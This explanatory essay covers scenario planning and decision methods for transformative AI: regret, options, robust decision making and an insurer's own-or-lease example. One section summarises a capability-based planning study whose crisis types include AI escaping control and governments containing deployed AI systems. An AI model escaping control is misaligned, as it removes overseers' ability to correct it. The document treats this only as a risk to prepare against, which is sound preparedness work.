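In their 2026 introduction to a set of new studies, Chermack and colleagues describe a case in which managers rejected a scenario that turned out to be close to the truth. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs American human spaceflight, asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. At a retreat in 2006, many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and wrote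 their own scenarios, in which the centre stayed dominant. SpaceX, a private company, first carried NASA astronauts into orbit in 2020.

In their study, Steven González and Loizos Heracleous argue that the rejected scenarios still changed the centre, because leaders gradually took up the idea of linking partners and formed alliances with industry. González had worked at NASA for more than three decades, which gave him access outsiders lack and perhaps some attachment to the project. The centre might have formed the same alliances without the scenarios, because commercial spaceflight arrived.

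The same collection includes the study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies. Only some could point to a definite change in investment, business model or risk management. The study relied on public reports, so it would have missed changes that companies kept private. The researchers also observed that companies often leave this work to consultants, which reduces what their own managers learn. An insurer that bought a finished set of AI scenarios would run the same risk.

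### What the experiments found

Experiments can separate the effect of scenarios from everything else that happens in a company, though usually over hours rather than years. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker asked business students to estimate future quantities by giving ranges they were confident would contain the true value. People usually make such ranges too narrow. After working with scenarios, the students widened theirs, by roughly half in one experiment. But when the scenarios were too extreme for the students to believe, the ranges narrowed. A board that receives a far-fetched story about AI without the reasoning behind it could therefore become more confident that little will change.

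Wider ranges are an improvement only if the earlier ones were too narrow, and the students were not spending real money. *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, examined decisions more directly in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. It tested for *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. For example, more people support a project described as having a 70 per cent chance of success than one described as having a 30 per cent chance of failure. Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved the students' decisions compared with conventional planning tools, but students had to complete the whole process to get the full benefit. The researchers judged decisions about a classroom case, which had no real outcome to check them against.

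In a 2015 study, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues had expert practitioners judge long-range investments in transport infrastructure before and after using scenarios in planning workshops. The scenarios did not make them consistently more or less confident. Experts tended to favour an investment more after working with a scenario in which it did well, and less after one in which it did badly. After using several scenarios, they leaned towards more flexible options.

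This is the most useful result for planning around AI because it suggests that the choice of scenarios affects the decision. If every scenario the insurer's directors read shows gradual AI progress, they will probably become more comfortable with the long lease. However, the experiment measured judgements in workshops and could not show whether anyone later built a different road or port.

Newer research has concentrated on what participants learn. Galang and colleagues (2025) found that scenario planning for environmental problems improved participants' understanding of how the parts of a system interact and increased their trust in each other. Chermack and colleagues, including Schoemaker and Phadnis, who both favour the method, call for better ways to measure the quality and effects of scenarios.

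### Foresight and profits

René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum's *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (2018) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect on company results. It rated the foresight practices of 83 large companies in 2008 against how much foresight each one needed, which was more in fast-changing industries. In 2015, the companies whose practices had matched their needs were 33 per cent more profitable than the average, and the growth in their market value was 200 per cent higher.

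A 33 per cent advantage would raise a profit margin of 12 per cent to 16 per cent, which is a large gain to attribute to planning. Rohrbeck and Kum measured foresight in 2008 and performance in 2015, so the later profits cannot have paid for the earlier foresight. But companies that were already doing well in 2008 could more easily afford a foresight team, and profitable companies tend to stay profitable. Good management might also explain both the foresight and the profits. And the group of well-prepared companies was small, so a few very successful ones could have raised its average.

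Researchers could settle more of this by offering scenario-planning training to a random half of a large group of companies and comparing the two halves' investments some years later. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and companies facing a sudden change from AI can't wait for the result. So far, there is evidence that scenarios can change what people consider and how they judge an investment, but whether they raise profits is unproven.

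### Own or lease

Planners can make a scenario more likely to affect a decision by including that decision in it. Suppose an insurer can buy its headquarters from its landlord. Over the next fifteen years, owning the building would be worth more than a flexible lease if offices keep their value, and much less if transformative AI empties them.

| | Without transformative AI | With transformative AI |
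|---|---|---|
| Own | +30 | −60 |
| Lease | +20 | −5 |

If *p* is the probability of transformative AI, the expected value of owning is 30 − 90p and that of leasing is 20 − 25p. They are equal when

30 − 90p = 20 − 25p

so p = 10 ÷ 65, or about 15 per cent. Below that the insurer should own, and above it the insurer should lease.

| Probability | Own | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25.5 | 18.75 |
| 15% | 16.5 | 16.25 |
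| 30% | 3 | 12.5 |

As with the earlier choice between leases, the directors can have different forecasts as long as all of them fall on the same side of the threshold. Near the threshold, choosing the wrong option does little harm.

The probability has to cover the period in which AI's arrival would cause the loss. The forecasting panel's figures for the next fifteen years, from 20 per cent to about one in three, are all above the threshold. But someone who puts the median date 25 years away, and assumes the same chance of arrival each year, gives AI a 34 per cent chance of arriving within fifteen years and only 13 per cent within five. If the insurer would lose the £60 million only if AI arrived in the first five years, that person should vote to buy.

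Planners who refuse to use probabilities can apply *minimax regret*. For each future, they work out how much worse each choice is than the best one available, then pick the choice whose largest regret is smallest. Leasing earns 10 less than owning without transformative AI, while owning does 55 worse than leasing with it, so the insurer leases to limit its largest regret to 10. Wack's team used the same idea in 1973, when it estimated how much Shell would regret preparing for an oil shock that came five or fifteen years late.

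A weakness of minimax regret is that it ignores probability, so the insurer would lease even if the chance of transformative AI were one in a million. Every scenario on the list gets full weight, so the person who writes the list has a great deal of influence over the decision.

### Keeping options open

The insurer might not have to choose now. Suppose the landlord would lease it the building for two years and let it buy afterwards at today's price. If the insurer could be sure by then whether transformative AI was coming, it would own in one case and lease in the other. At a probability of 20 per cent, that would be worth

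0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−5) = £23 million

which is £8 million more than the £15 million from simply leasing. At a probability of 2 per cent the gain is only about £1 million, because the insurer would almost certainly buy anyway. An option is worth most when the decision is close. Since two years of signposts would not make anyone certain, the insurer should pay a good deal less than £8 million for it.

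Waiting also carries the risk that competitors will act first. Chermack and colleagues describe Han Smit and Thras Moraitis's "option games", which combine scenarios with the valuation of options and with game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose. Smit and Moraitis apply the method to an airport that can expand in stages and to a mining company's acquisitions. A company that waits keeps its flexibility, but one that commits early may discourage rivals. Waiting seems the better choice for the insurer's building, because no rival gains much by buying it first. Waiting is riskier for its claims software, because a rival that adopts good software early can undercut the insurer's prices.

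### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out at RAND in 2003, starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for conditions the failures share, change the plan to protect against them, and test it again. They wait until the end to ask whether the conditions in which the improved plan still fails are likely enough to worry about.

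The method has mostly suited problems that analysts can model, such as water supply. In Southern California, RAND researchers tested a water agency's long-term plan against hundreds of simulated futures. The plan did worst when the region got much drier, imported water became scarcer and less rain soaked into the ground. The results gave managers a reason to monitor those conditions and to invest earlier in recycling and efficiency.

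Even a small version can help the insurer. The £60 million loss from owning is a guess, so its analysts could vary it:

| Loss from owning, with transformative AI | Probability above which leasing is better |
|---|---|
| £30 million | 29% |
| £60 million | 15% |
| £120 million | 8% |

If the loss would be £120 million, almost anyone who takes the possibility seriously should lease, but if it would be £30 million, the panel's 20 per cent is not enough to justify leasing. The directors would therefore learn more from an estimate of what an empty office building might sell for than from another forecast of AI progress. But the method can't supply possibilities that the model leaves out, so a model of the building that omits AI would pass thousands of tests without revealing that risk.

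### Planning for abilities

*Capability-based planning* means identifying abilities that would be useful in many different crises. Defence planners use it because they can't know which war they will have to fight. A government might find that it needs spare laboratories, a way to move hospital staff quickly, or an agreed person in charge, whatever the emergency.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues applied the method to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026). They chose four kinds of crisis: AI escaping control, AI concentrating power in a few hands, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each they varied three yes-or-no factors, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and collected 28 scenarios, chosen for variety, not likelihood. They listed 65 things a government might need to do, each pairing an action with a target, such as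 containing an AI system that is already in use.

For each ability in each scenario, they asked whether the ability would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored how much it would help and how much it would harm others. They then ranked the abilities under several rules a government might adopt. One rule favours abilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, and another counts only those that would change the outcome of a crisis.

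In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 abilities. Getting institutions to act together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the one that counted only decisive abilities. Getting institutions to act together was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing AI systems already in use. Governments would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 abilities in advance. In some scenarios where AI escaped control, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government missing any one of them might fail.

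Mengesha and colleagues say that they treat these results as tentative, and readers should too. The research team did the rating itself, and nobody rated any of the 1,820 pairings in the full table more than twice. The method does not show how well prepared any government is or when it should spend the money.

Leaving out probabilities also makes every scenario count equally, so a type of emergency implicitly gains weight by appearing in more scenarios. The study cites the United States, where 12 of 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism. An ability useful only against terrorists would have looked valuable in 80 per cent of emergencies. Choosing scenarios by declared factors makes this bias easier to see but does not remove it.

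Even so, the study points to some cheap steps that would make sense under most forecasts. A government could name the institution that would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and check whether its officials know whom to call at the AI companies and in allied countries. Naming a lead institution would have helped the people who ran Exercise Alice. An insurer could also look for steps that are useful in many scenarios. For example, a trained reserve of people who can handle claims without the usual systems would help after a cyberattack, in a pandemic and during a failed software change.

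### When caution has no limit

A common argument for preparing now is that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards and officials might have to write rules in a panic. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepare now will have paid early for testing laboratories and technical staff, which are useful anyway.

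However, money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from small competitors, hold back open-source software and block defensive uses of AI. These losses are easy to overlook because no one can count the inventions that nobody pursued. The argument for precaution can also justify almost any measure, since someone can always point to a catastrophe large enough to outweigh the harm it does.

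In the own-or-lease example, if a worried director insists that owning could lose £6 billion, the threshold drops from 15 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent, and the decision rests on a number that no one can check. But the insurer can't lose more than it has. The worst loss it could absorb is its £180 million of spare capital, which puts the threshold at about 5 per cent. The board can still disagree about whether the AI scenario is that likely, but directors can't keep lowering the threshold by suggesting larger losses.

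Governments have no such ceiling when a danger threatens the whole population, so they have to limit the argument in other ways. They can ask how much a measure would reduce the danger and what harm it would do if the danger never came. Sarma and colleagues mostly favour measures that are useful on any timeline, but for security they would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a laboratory for testing dangerous models costs little compared with needing one and not having it. That exception is easier to defend for a testing laboratory than for a ban on training new models, which could cost a great deal if the danger is decades away.
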